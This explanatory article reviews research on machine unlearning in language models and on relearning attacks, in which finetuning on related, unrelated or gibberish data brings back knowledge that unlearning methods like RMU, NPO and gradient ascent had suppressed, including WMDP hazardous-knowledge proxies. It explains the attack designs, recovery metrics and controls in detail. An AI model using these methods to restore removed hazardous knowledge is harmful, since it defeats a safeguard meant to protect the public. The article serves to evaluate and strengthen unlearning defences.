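# Harmless Finetuning and Related-Data Finetuning as Attacks on Unlearned Models

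## What is an unlearned model, and how can finetuning undo the unlearning?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge. Developers of large language models use it against dangerous technical knowledge, private data and copyrighted text. The resulting unlearned model is usually the same network with somewhat different weights, the numbers that training sets. Anyone who can train the model further can change those weights again. Finetuning, which is further training on a modest amount of new data, often brings the unlearned knowledge back even when the new data do not contain it. This effect, called relearning, is usually strongest when the new data resemble the unlearned material. Researchers disagree about how far unrelated data, such as school mathematics problems, can bring the knowledge back, and the answer varies with the unlearning method.

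In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made a model unlearn some of the invented authors it had learned about from question-and-answer pairs. When they prompted it to complete a list of one author's books, it wrongly answered "Tensor Law". They then finetuned it on pairs that mention only a different book by the same author, and it correctly answered "Le Petit Sultan", a title that appears nowhere in the finetuning data. This suggests that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge (still stored in the weights, but no longer expressed) rather than removed it. An experimenter can test this by giving the same finetuning to a control model that never saw the forgotten material.

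### Why developers unlearn instead of retraining

Privacy was the first reason for unlearning. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data deleted, and a person may invoke it after a company has already trained a model on the data. Copyright is another reason, since models can reproduce memorised passages of books. Using unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge is more recent. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that much of what helps an attacker in biology or computer security also helps a doctor or a defender, so removing it makes the model less useful to them too.

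In principle, the developer can simply remove the forget set, the data whose content the model should lose, and train a new model from scratch on the remaining data, called the retain set. In practice, "retain set" usually means a smaller collection, often from a neighbouring subject such as general biology, that developers use during unlearning to preserve everything else the model has learned.

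The formal definition of unlearning takes this retrained model as its standard. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, write $D$ for the training data, $S$ for the forget set, $A$ for the training procedure and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. Both procedures involve chance, so each yields a distribution over possible weights. Unlearning succeeds, to within two small numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if for every set $R$ of possible weights

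$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta,$$

and if the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. With both numbers near zero, nobody could tell from the weights whether the developer had retrained or unlearned. A model that met this standard would also be safe from relearning, in the sense that finetuning could get no more out of it than out of a retrained model. Two models that nobody can tell apart stay that way after the same further training.

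Retraining is impractical, though, because large language models train on trillions of tokens (pieces of words) and every new deletion request would require another full run. Some exact methods reduce the work by splitting the training data into parts and retraining only the part that contains the deleted item, but Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, judge their overhead prohibitive at this scale. Developers therefore settle for approximate unlearning, typically a short finetuning run on the finished model. Approximate unlearning carries no guarantee, and none of the methods Shankar and colleagues survey makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

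The word "unlearning" also covers two different aims, as Triantafillou and colleagues argue. One aim is to delete a record on request, which requires undoing only that record's influence. The unlearned model may still predict some of the record's details if a model retrained without the record would predict them from other data. The other aim is to remove hazardous knowledge. In this case the forget set is only a sample of the training text on the subject, but the model should end up as if it had never trained on any of that text. This is harder because the forgetting has to extend beyond the examples the developer supplies.

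### The unlearning methods

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on the forget set, and it has no built-in stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that a model under plain gradient ascent soon loses its general abilities and produces gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

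Gradient difference adds a counterweight by training normally on the retain set at the same time. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, give the loss to minimise as

$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(S_F, w) + L(S_R, w),$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $S_F$ for the forget set, $S_R$ for the retain set, and $L$ for the average loss over a set. The minus sign makes the procedure push the first loss up while it holds the second down.

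Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. NPO treats each answer in the forget set as a rejected answer, with no preferred answer to pair it with, and trains the model to give it a lower probability than the original model did. The training updates shrink as the answer becomes unlikely, so according to Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the model approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent.

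SCRUB alternates between two steps. The first moves the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's. The second moves its predictions on the retain set towards the original model's and also trains on that set as usual.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets the model's activations, the internal values that each layer passes to the next, rather than its outputs. At one chosen layer, it steers the activations for forget-set text towards a fixed random direction and enlarges them, which makes them hard for later layers to use. It also keeps the activations for retain-set text close to those of the original model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They update only three layers, and they concede that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it unlearns it.

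### What the test scores mean

Li and colleagues also built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the main test for hazardous knowledge. It consists of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, with 3,668 questions in the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark*. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material, so the score measures dangerous knowledge only indirectly. A low score suggests that a model lacks what someone would need to make a weapon, but a high score does not show that the model could help build one. The biology forget set is a collection of research papers that does not include the test questions, so the forgetting has to carry over from the papers to the questions.

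Random guessing scores about 25% on such a test. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 63.7% on the biology questions before unlearning, 43.8% after SCRUB and 31.2% after RMU. On MMLU, a broad exam in the same format, its score fell from 58.1% to 51.2% after SCRUB and 57.1% after RMU, so RMU lowered the biology score more and the general score less. RMU's biology score is still above chance, though Li and colleagues describe it as nearly random. The biology part has 1,273 questions, according to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), and on that many questions guessing would score between roughly 22.6% and 27.4% nineteen times out of twenty. Some studies drop the four options and have a second model grade written answers from 1 to 10. This is a harder test, because a model may pick the right letter and still be unable to write out the answer.

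TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, uses 200 authors invented by GPT-4, with 20 question-and-answer pairs for each. The experimenter finetunes a model on all of them, then has it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictitious, the model can only have learned about them from this finetuning, and retraining without the forgotten authors takes little enough compute to provide a real comparison. The main score, forget quality, is based on how strongly the model prefers a true answer to false ones. It is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the distribution of these preferences in the unlearned model with the distribution in a model finetuned only on the retained authors. A high value means that the test finds no significant difference between the two, while a value below 0.05 means that the unlearning has left a detectable trace.

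Many papers report a simpler metric on TOFU, ROUGE, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer. It runs from 0 to 1 and has no fixed chance level. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before it was trained on TOFU's fictional authors, just from producing plausible sentences, and 0.98 afterwards. A fall to 0.36, rather than to 0, would therefore look like complete forgetting.

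Eldan and Russinovich (2023) introduced *Who's Harry Potter?* as a demonstration of unlearning. They finetuned a model on text in which generic words replaced distinctive ones. Afterwards it completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that other researchers soon challenged the result by finding passages the model still seemed to recognise. There is no single official score for this unlearning task. Hu and colleagues count how often the model produces a name it was meant to forget, such as Hermione Granger, and separately measure ROUGE overlap with sentences from the books. A model without the memorised text scores about 0.14 on the overlap test.

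### Who can finetune, and how

Finetuning all of a large model's weights means adjusting billions of numbers, which requires powerful hardware. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) greatly reduces this requirement. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank-8 correction, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

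Developers can use LoRA for the unlearning as well as the finetuning. Hu and colleagues warn that unlearning done this way is easier to undo, though their scores from a grading model are inconclusive. After gradient ascent through LoRA, finetuning on related public text raised the score from 1.67 to 5.2, compared with a rise from 1.27 to 6.2 in their example with full-weight unlearning.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can finetune it. For an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, that means anyone with suitable hardware. Customers of a finetuning service can also finetune a model by uploading examples, and they get access to the customised model without holding its weights. Neither group needs the original model or the full forget set. But a company that keeps its weights private can run the unlearning again after a customer's finetuning, just before it serves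 the model. For that reason, Li and colleagues did not set out to counter finetuning after unlearning, and they say their approach does not deal with relearning in open models. Who is at risk depends a good deal on what data is needed to undo the unlearning.

### From the forget set to gibberish

The data that experimenters have used for finetuning run, roughly from nearest to farthest, as follows:

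1. The forget set itself. If the data contain the tested answers, the model may simply learn them again. Hu and colleagues make this complaint about an earlier experiment that finetuned on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked who Harry's friends are.
2. Other items from the same distribution, such as pairs about an author's other books.
3. Public text on the topic, for instance a general article about influenza for a model that has unlearned hazardous virology.
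4. The retain set.
5. Unrelated text, such as school mathematics.
6. Gibberish, which shows whether merely disturbing the weights is enough.

Related-data finetuning means training on text that is part of the forget set, or close to it, but does not contain the tested answers. Harmless finetuning means training on data unrelated to the forgotten material.

How closely the retain set resembles the forget set varies. In TOFU, the retain set consists of more invented authors, in the same question-and-answer format as the forgotten ones, so it is closer to the forget set than any public article could be. For RMU, Li and colleagues collected retain sets of ordinary biology and computing text but ended up using WikiText, a collection of general Wikipedia articles. RMU worked better when the retain and forget sets differed clearly in content, and they chose WikiText to keep the model from relearning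 the forgotten material during unlearning. This made the unlearning less precise, and RMU also removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

Papers use the word "benign" for several of these kinds of data. Li and colleagues use it for the text on which RMU preserves the model's activations, in their case WikiText. The "benign relearning" in the subtitle of *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* mostly involves related data, either public articles on the forgotten topic or part of the forget set without the tested answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) extends the phrase to data "only loosely related (or even seemingly unrelated)" to the target. So a report that benign finetuning undid some unlearning may mean that a model regained knowledge of virology from articles about influenza, or that it did so from text with no visible connection to virology.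 The second would be much more worrying for anyone who releases a model. Readers can tell which happened only from the description of the finetuning data.

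## How can relearned knowledge be told apart from knowledge taught afresh?

When the finetuning data contain the tested answers, a better score is not a way to tell whether the facts remained in the weights after unlearning, because a model never trained on those facts would improve too. The same problem arises when the data contain only clues to the answers, and these can be hard to notice.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found such hints in TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. They turned it into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and finetuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy rose significantly on held-out questions, which they say concern different people. The rise could not have been recovered knowledge, because Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed. Feng and colleagues attribute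 it to spurious correlations, meaning regularities in the questions that help a model answer correctly without any information about the person. In an unlearned model, the same rise would have looked like relearning.

The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an older measure called relearn time, the number of epochs (passes through the forgotten data) that an unlearned model needs to regain its original accuracy on those data. A fast return suggests that much of the knowledge survived. But the data contain the answers, so the model may be learning them afresh, and without a reliable baseline nobody can say how fast the return must be to show that knowledge survived.

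### Training on some forgotten facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test in which the finetuning data should not be able to teach the answers. It starts from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Treat the answer as a random variable $Y$, as if the training text might have given either year, and write $\theta$ for the trained weights, which depend on $Y$. An unlearning process $U$ fully removes the answer if and only if

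$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true answer had been the other year, the unlearned weights would be no different, apart from the randomness of training. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Any model with a rough grasp of history can rule out a founding date a million years ago, whatever it has unlearned.

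Deeb and Roger approximate this quantity with an experiment:

1. The developer collects facts that the model knows and that nobody could infer from one another, even with the rest of the training data to hand.
2. The developer splits the facts at random into two parts, T and V, and has the model unlearn both.
3. An attacker, who has the unlearned weights and the facts in T, finetunes the model on T.
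4. The experimenter measures the model's accuracy on V.

Since T contains no information about V, a high score on V can only come from knowledge that was still in the weights. Training on T can expose that knowledge because the same unlearning process acted on both T and V. If that process mainly made the model less likely to answer, reversing the effect on T may also reverse it on V.

Deeb and Roger call this attack retraining on T, and they present it as one attack among many that someone might try. The developer's goal is an unlearning method that holds up against the best of them:

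$$U^* = \arg\min_U \max_{\text{Attack}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T \cup V}(\theta))\big)\right].$$

The developer first unlearns T and V together. The attacker then uses T to recover as much of the unlearned knowledge as possible, and the score is the accuracy on V, averaged over random splits. A high score proves that knowledge survived, but some may remain even when the score is low, because this particular attack may have missed it.

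In Deeb and Roger's experiments, T contains four fifths of the facts the model was supposed to forget. Finetuning on T is therefore related-data finetuning, even though T contains none of the tested answers. The results don't show what finetuning on school mathematics or other harmless data would do.

### What survived unlearning

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four sets of facts. *Years* contains questions about when 20th-century events took place. The second set uses categories of MMLU questions that share little information with one another. *WMDP-Deduped* is a version of the hazardous-knowledge test without skill-based questions and near-duplicates. The filter kept only 785 of 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, and most of those it removed would not have compromised the test. The fourth set, *Random Birthdays*, pairs random names with random years of birth,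 so the model first has to learn it through finetuning. For each set, T had 628 questions and V had 157.

They tried RMU, gradient difference and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and the test used four-choice questions, so a method could not succeed just by blocking one format. They also considered only unlearning that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on retained material. Their summary figure is the

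$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}.$$

For facts the model had learned in pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text, the rate was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning did not help much. On *Years*, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, the level of guessing, and retraining on T still restored high accuracy on V. The need to spare the model's other abilities therefore does not explain why the facts stayed in the weights.

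For the birthdays, recovery was still high after RMU but stayed below 35% after the other two methods. If the original model scores close to 100% on these facts, guessing among four options already gives a recovery rate of about 25%, so these two methods seem to have removed most of what the model had learned about the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that finetuning stores facts superficially, in a way that later training can easily reverse. They tested only one such dataset, and the result was fragile. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining on T did recover the facts.

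Invented facts are the easiest test facts to control, but they may make unlearning look more robust than it would be on pretrained knowledge. For that reason, *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) avoids TOFU, which uses invented facts, and tests only on content the base model already has.

### Can the test miss hidden knowledge?

Deeb and Roger checked their test on a model that they knew still contained the supposedly unlearned facts. They trained birthdays into the first half of the model's layers, with the second half frozen, until it scored 98%. Then they froze the first half and ran the unlearning only on the second, so the facts had to remain in the first half. To make the hiding as selective as possible, they also trained the model to retain other people's birthdays during unlearning. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays targeted for unlearning and was 82% on the others. Retraining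 on T quickly brought accuracy on the targeted birthdays back up to 83%.

The test can therefore find facts that a model hides separately for each person. Deeb and Roger caution that this may not carry over fully to less artificial cases. They note that the test could fail if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because undoing the hiding for the facts in T would then leave those in V hidden.

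In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) divided the WMDP questions into three parts, A, B and C, and had a model unlearn them in stages, so that different mechanisms would suppress different parts. Training on quiz questions from B then left accuracy on A at 31%, not far above chance, while training on the raw text that corresponds to B brought it to 44%. The first result alone might have led an experimenter to conclude that A was largely gone. Some of the extra rise from raw text could be fresh teaching, since the text may touch on A's answers in a way that separate quiz questions do not. Finding out would require a comparison with a model that had never seen A.

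The test also has practical limits. It takes far more compute than running a benchmark because it needs a search over training settings for every model. It also needs facts that are almost independent of one another, so it can't be applied to skills such as writing code, which nobody can split into two halves that share nothing. And safety may not require full removal, because making knowledge hard enough to reach could be sufficient. Deeb and Roger reply that this difficulty is hard to measure and that developers have tended to overestimate it.

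### Recovery, the gap and the control model

The recovery rate does not subtract a baseline, which makes it a poor tool for comparing two kinds of finetuning. A model that scored 65 before unlearning and 27 afterwards would have a rate of about 42% before anyone had finetuned it at all. Normalised recovery, or simply recovery, instead measures the share of the loss that finetuning restores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{unlearned}}}{a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

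where each $a$ is an accuracy on the forgotten facts. It is 0 if finetuning changes nothing and 1 (or 100%) if the model gets back to where it started. It can be negative if finetuning makes the score even worse. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) rescales answer probabilities in the same way.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied the T and V design to the cybersecurity questions of WMDP. RMU lowered the original model's score from 57.6% to 28.7%, and training on T raised it to 54.6%, recovering about 90% of the loss. With the most resistant combination of methods tested, training on T raised the score from 25.9% to only 31.6%, recovering 18% of the loss. Dividing 31.6 by 57.6 would instead give 55% and make a fairly successful defence look much weaker.

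Normalised recovery means little when unlearning has barely lowered the score, because the denominator is then tiny. A model can also score below chance after unlearning, and a return to chance then counts as recovery even though the model knows no more than before. Qian and colleagues handle this by treating any score under 25% as 25%. Readers also need to check how a paper defines "recovery rate", because Qian and colleagues use the term for a different quantity, the rise under one unlearning method divided by the rise under another.

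The gap between the two kinds of finetuning is then

$$\text{gap} = \text{recovery}_{\text{related}} - \text{recovery}_{\text{harmless}} = \frac{a_{\text{related}} - a_{\text{harmless}}}{a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

The gap between the two recoveries does not show on its own whether unlearning worked. It could be zero because neither kind of data brings back any knowledge or because both bring back all of it, so the two recoveries have to be reported with the gap.

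The gap also combines relearning with fresh teaching, and separating them requires a control model that never learned the facts. Anything the control gains from the same finetuning comes from the data. Deeb and Roger ran this check for the birthdays by training such a model on T. The best score they could get on V was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing, which supports their claim that the facts are independent.

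For other data, the control can gain a great deal. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), image classifiers retrained without one class of pictures went from 0% to between 39% and 86% accuracy on that class under one relearning attack. *UNO* (2025) gave image generators 50 training updates on 20 examples of what they had unlearned, and compared them with a generator retrained without that material. Every unlearned model relearned less than the control on handwritten digits, but more than the control on photographs of faces. Without the control, nobody could have seen that only the face results are evidence of leftover knowledge.

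Proper controls are scarce for language models because they require the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. Experimenters have three partial substitutes. They can insert invented facts, at the risk of making unlearning look too good. They can use a model older than the facts, as Feng and colleagues did with Phi-1.5, though it will differ from the unlearned model in other ways. They can also choose facts so independent of one another that a control would gain nothing, as Deeb and Roger did. Feng and colleagues also want experimenters to state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may put into the model, but they admit there is no good way to measure it yet.

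### Giving both kinds of data the same chance

A gap in recovery between harmless and related data is informative only if the two finetuning runs are otherwise comparable, most obviously in the amount of training. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), an attacker retrained a model on two of five forgotten topics and tested it on the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 training steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. If an experimenter trained on mathematics for 200 steps and on related text for 1,000, some of the gap would come from the extra steps. Using equal numbers of examples does not fully solve this, since one example may be a single question and another a page of text.

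The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, can matter as much. Deeb and Roger tested a model specifically protected against finetuning and found that retraining still worked after a wide enough search for a good rate. A poorly chosen rate could likewise make harmless data seem unable to restore knowledge. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* uses a single rate for every model, so that only the starting point differs. This suits a comparison of unlearning methods, but when the data differ, one rate may suit one kind better than the other. It seems safer to try the same range of rates on each. Deeb and Roger try six, from $10^{-7}$ to $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$.

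Experimenters must also choose which version of the finetuned model to report. Deeb and Roger measure accuracy after each of six epochs and report the highest, using the learning rate that does best on V. Sondej and colleagues report the worst result for the defender over ten epochs. This is reasonable for a safety test, since a determined attacker would also look for the best version. But the highest of many noisy scores tends to be above the true score even if the model has learned nothing, which may explain part of the 31.2% in the birthday control. If the related-data score is the best of 36 measurements and the harmless-data score comes from a single run, selection alone will produce a gap, so the control needs the same number of attempts.

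A model's score on forgotten material can also rise because finetuning partly repairs the general damage done by unlearning. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), gradient ascent had reduced a model's general accuracy to 26%. A relearning attack raised its score on the forgotten material by 17 points, but it also raised its general accuracy to 55%. Sondej and colleagues guard against this by stopping every unlearning method at the same small amount of damage to ordinary text prediction. Some standard methods barely unlearn anything under that limit, so the researchers report the probability of the forgotten answers after the attack instead of the share of the loss recovered.

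### A worked example

Suppose a model scores 65 on a set of facts before unlearning them and 27 afterwards. The experimenter finetunes one copy of the unlearned model on harmless data and another on related data, with the same budget, and also finetunes a control model on the related data.

| Model and finetuning data | Before | After | Rise | Share of the 38 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model, harmless data | 27 | 35 | 8 | 21% |
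| Unlearned model, related data | 27 | 60 | 33 | 87% |
| Control model, related data | 27 | 33 | 6 | 16% |

Recovery is 21% with harmless data and 87% with related data, a gap of 66 points. The control had nothing to relearn but still rose by 6 on the related data. Fresh teaching thus accounts for 16 of the 87 points, and relearning accounts for the other 71. If the control gains nothing from the harmless data, the corrected gap is 50 points.

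The correction is rough because it assumes that the unlearned model learns as much from the data as the control does. The unlearned model may still have held some of the facts that the control had to learn from scratch, or it may learn more slowly after unlearning, as the digit generators in *UNO* apparently did. In either case, the 71 points would be too low.

Sampling error makes small recoveries hard to measure precisely. Deeb and Roger estimate that their accuracies, each based on two runs of 157 questions, are uncertain by up to 5.5 percentage points. An error of that size in the accuracy after harmless finetuning would change the measured recovery of 21% by 14 percentage points. Measuring small recoveries from harmless data therefore requires large test sets. Multiple-choice scores may also overstate recovery.

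### The gap that perfect unlearning would leave

It would be natural to expect no gap at all after perfect unlearning, but this is true only for some data. A perfectly unlearned model behaves like the control, even after further training, so the gap it leaves is the difference between what the two kinds of data teach the control:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{perfect}} = \frac{c_{\text{related}} - c_{\text{harmless}}}{a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

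where $c_{\text{related}}$ and $c_{\text{harmless}}$ are the control's scores after each kind of finetuning.

In the invented example, a perfectly unlearned model would rise from 27 to 33 after finetuning on the related data and stay at 27 after finetuning on the harmless data, again assuming that the harmless data teach the control nothing. This gap would appear even though no trace of the forgotten knowledge remained in the weights. No unlearning method could remove it, because the knowledge comes from the finetuning data. An article about a virus, for example, will help any capable model answer some questions about that virus. A defence that closed this gap too would have to make the model worse at learning the subject, which is a different aim from making it forget.

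When the related data are independent of the tested facts, the control learns nothing about those facts from the data, and there is no gap if unlearning was perfect. Deeb and Roger therefore require that training on the related facts (T) should not raise accuracy on the tested facts (V) in a model that has learned neither. A clear gap on such facts is evidence that unlearning left knowledge behind and that related data are better at recovering it.

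Even then, T and the harmless data can differ in format. T consists of four-choice questions, and training on them may teach a model to handle that format, while training on ordinary prose would not. An experimenter can remove this difference by writing the harmless data as four-choice questions too, for instance about school mathematics.

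## How much easier is relearning with data close to what was forgotten?

In experiments that compare related with unrelated data, finetuning on related data recovers more of the performance lost in unlearning, by a margin that ranges from about a sixth of the loss to nearly all of it. Hu and colleagues found the widest margins, using gibberish as the unrelated text. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) found the narrowest in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, where they finetuned a model on as much unrelated text as it had unlearned. The two groups' models were also damaged to different degrees before finetuning, which affects how the margins should be interpreted.

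### Recovering words that the data leave out

Hu and colleagues first finetuned unlearned models on parts of the forget set that do not contain the tested answers. For TOFU, they used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 unlearn 200 question-and-answer pairs about ten invented authors. The finetuning data mentioned only one book by each author, and the test asked for the others. An answer counted only if it contained the exact title of one of those other books, so "The Whispering Heart" failed if the real title was "The Whisper of Hearts".

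In a Harry Potter experiment, researchers trained Llama-2-7B on the novels, quiz questions and fan discussions, then applied the unlearning method from *Who's Harry Potter?*. They finetuned the unlearned model on one of the books, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger", and then asked it ten quiz questions whose answer is Hermione Granger.

In both experiments, the success rate exceeded 70% when unlearning had run for only a few steps. Longer unlearning made the missing words harder to recover, but longer finetuning did not always make recovery easier. In TOFU, the success rate fell at every level of unlearning once finetuning went past 40 steps. In Hu and colleagues' "Le Petit Sultan" example, the model produced rambling text about French cooking after 15 finetuning steps and the right title after 30. After 48 steps it produced "Promise by the River Algiers", an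 imitation of the title in the question. They attribute this to overfitting, in which a model copies its finetuning data too closely. Testing the model only at 48 steps would have missed that the title could be recovered.

A copy of Phi-1.5 that had never learned about the authors was also finetuned on the same data, and it never produced a missing title. A model that had learned about the authors and then unlearned them for 30 steps produced the titles 40% of the time after 30 steps of finetuning and 20% of the time after 60, so the titles must have come from the weights. The quiz about Hermione has no such control, and one would be hard to build, since Llama-2's pretraining data almost certainly included text about her.

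Neither experiment tested unrelated data, so they show that finetuning on related data works but not how much better it is than using unrelated data. The same is true of Deeb and Roger's recovery rates of at least 88% on independent facts.

### Recovering knowledge with public text

An attacker may not have any of the forget set, so Hu and colleagues also tried text that anyone could find or generate. For WMDP, they picked 15 questions that the unlearned model could no longer answer, found public articles related to each, and had GPT-4 write general background. They filtered out any text that contained an answer. They tested the model on 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 graded its answers from 1 to 10.

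In the Harry Potter experiment, Llama-2-7B-chat was trained to memorise eight paragraphs of one novel and then to unlearn them. It was then finetuned on a GPT-4 essay about the three main characters, which contained none of the novel's wording. The test gave the model the first half of each of 15 short passages and measured how closely its continuation matched the book.

The table shows the scores after unlearning and after finetuning. The original Zephyr-7B scored 5.92 on the WMDP answers, and the original model used for the passages scored 0.84.

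| Unlearning method | WMDP answers (1 to 10) | Recovery | Harry Potter passages (ROUGE) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.27 → 6.20 | 106% | 0.19 → 0.78 | 91% |
| Gradient difference | 1.29 → 6.13 | 105% | 0.23 → 0.53 | 49% |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 2.19 → 6.14 | 106% | 0.01 → 0.51 | 60% |
| NPO | 1.29 → 4.97 | 79% | 0.03 → 0.72 | 85% |
| SCRUB | 1.06 → 5.87 | 99% | 0.03 → 0.44 | 51% |

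The KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. Llama-3-8B gave similar results on WMDP, with recoveries between 75% and 124%.

The WMDP figures probably overstate relearning. A recovery above 100% means the finetuned model did better than the original, so the finetuning must have added either new information or a fuller style of answer that the grader scored higher. Hu and colleagues report no control for this experiment. Some of the unlearned models' answers were only strings of repeated word fragments, so part of the rise may come from finetuning restoring the models' general ability to write coherent text.

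The Harry Potter figures are more reliable, though they rest on only 15 passages. A Llama-2 model that had never memorised the passages still scored about 0.14 after finetuning on the same essay, so the essay taught it none of the book's wording. Three of the unlearned models scored well below 0.14. If their recovery is measured from 0.14 instead of from their own lower scores, it is 53% with the KL penalty, 83% after NPO and 43% after SCRUB.

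### Pairs of names

Hu and colleagues explain these results by the way most unlearning methods work. Their loss is an average over the tokens of each text in the forget set:

$$F(w) = \frac{c_2 + c_3 + \dots + c_n}{n},$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $n$ is the length of the text in tokens, and $c_t$ is the penalty that a given method applies to token number $t$, given all the tokens before it. Training on this loss makes each token less likely to follow the ones before it. But it does not remove the associations between different parts of the text. If finetuning makes the model produce the beginning of a forgotten text again, the rest may follow.

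They tested this idea with lists of names:

1. They trained Llama-2-7B on strings of common English names until it had memorised them. Some of the strings contained the pair "Anthony Mark", and they varied how often it appeared.
2. They had the model unlearn a set of strings of male names, until it no longer produced the pair.
3. They cut each of these strings off just after "Anthony" and finetuned the model on what was left. "Mark" did not appear in the finetuning data.
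4. They gave the model 100 prompts, each a shuffled list of names ending in "Anthony", and counted how often it continued with "Mark".

Repeating a pair strengthens the association between its two names, because the model is trained more often to predict one from the other. The next table shows how often the model produced "Mark" again.

| Times the pair appeared | After 7 finetuning steps | After 12 steps | After 17 steps |
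|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1% | 1% | 23% |
| 5 | 2% | 17% | 97% |
| 7 | 8% | 48% | 100% |

Finetuning the model only on "Anthony" lowered its loss on "Mark" along with its loss on "Anthony". A Llama-2 model that had not been trained on the lists did not produce the pair after the same finetuning. So the association had survived unlearning, and finetuning on one name was enough to bring back the other.

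The number of repetitions affected how quickly and how fully the model relearned a pair within 17 steps. A pair that had appeared seven times came back completely, while one that had appeared once did not come back at all. More training might have brought it back, but Hu and colleagues stopped at 17 steps. Repetition may also have made the model memorise the pair more firmly initially, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a strong association from that of a well-learned one.

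### Changing the finetuning text

Hu and colleagues then varied the text they used to finetune the model.

| Finetuning text | How often "Mark" followed "Anthony" |
|---|---|
| English names ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English female names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| No finetuning | 0% |

Assuming the original model would have completed the pair every time, the closest text did 91 percentage points better than gibberish, and the female names, which have the same format as the forgotten lists but don't include the name, did 80 points better. The Japanese text contains the name but did no better than gibberish, so the name alone was not enough.

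The smaller figures are rough. With 100 prompts, a 9% result is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 16%, and a 20% result with about 13% to 29%. The female names probably helped more than gibberish. Gibberish had some effect, which suggests that merely disturbing the weights can undo a little unlearning.

In a similar comparison on WMDP, they unlearned with gradient ascent and tested with multiple-choice questions. The unlearned model scored 24.7%, about the level of guessing. Finetuning on relevant general knowledge in English raised the score to 47.8%, and the same kind of text in German raised it to 43.8%. Gibberish left it almost unchanged at 25.1%. In another of their experiments, the original model scored 51.8% on the same questions. Relative to that score, finetuning recovered 85% of the lost accuracy with the English text, 70% with the German and 1% with gibberish. The gap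 over gibberish is therefore 84 percentage points for English and 69 for German.

These gaps are very large, but gibberish is an extreme choice of unrelated data. It has no grammar or subject, and training on it may even damage a model. Hu and colleagues did not test coherent unrelated text on WMDP, such as the mathematics problems or customer emails a user might finetune on. They also report only one score for each text, so their results don't show whether more training on gibberish would have closed the gap, although a rise of 0.4 points gives little reason to expect it.

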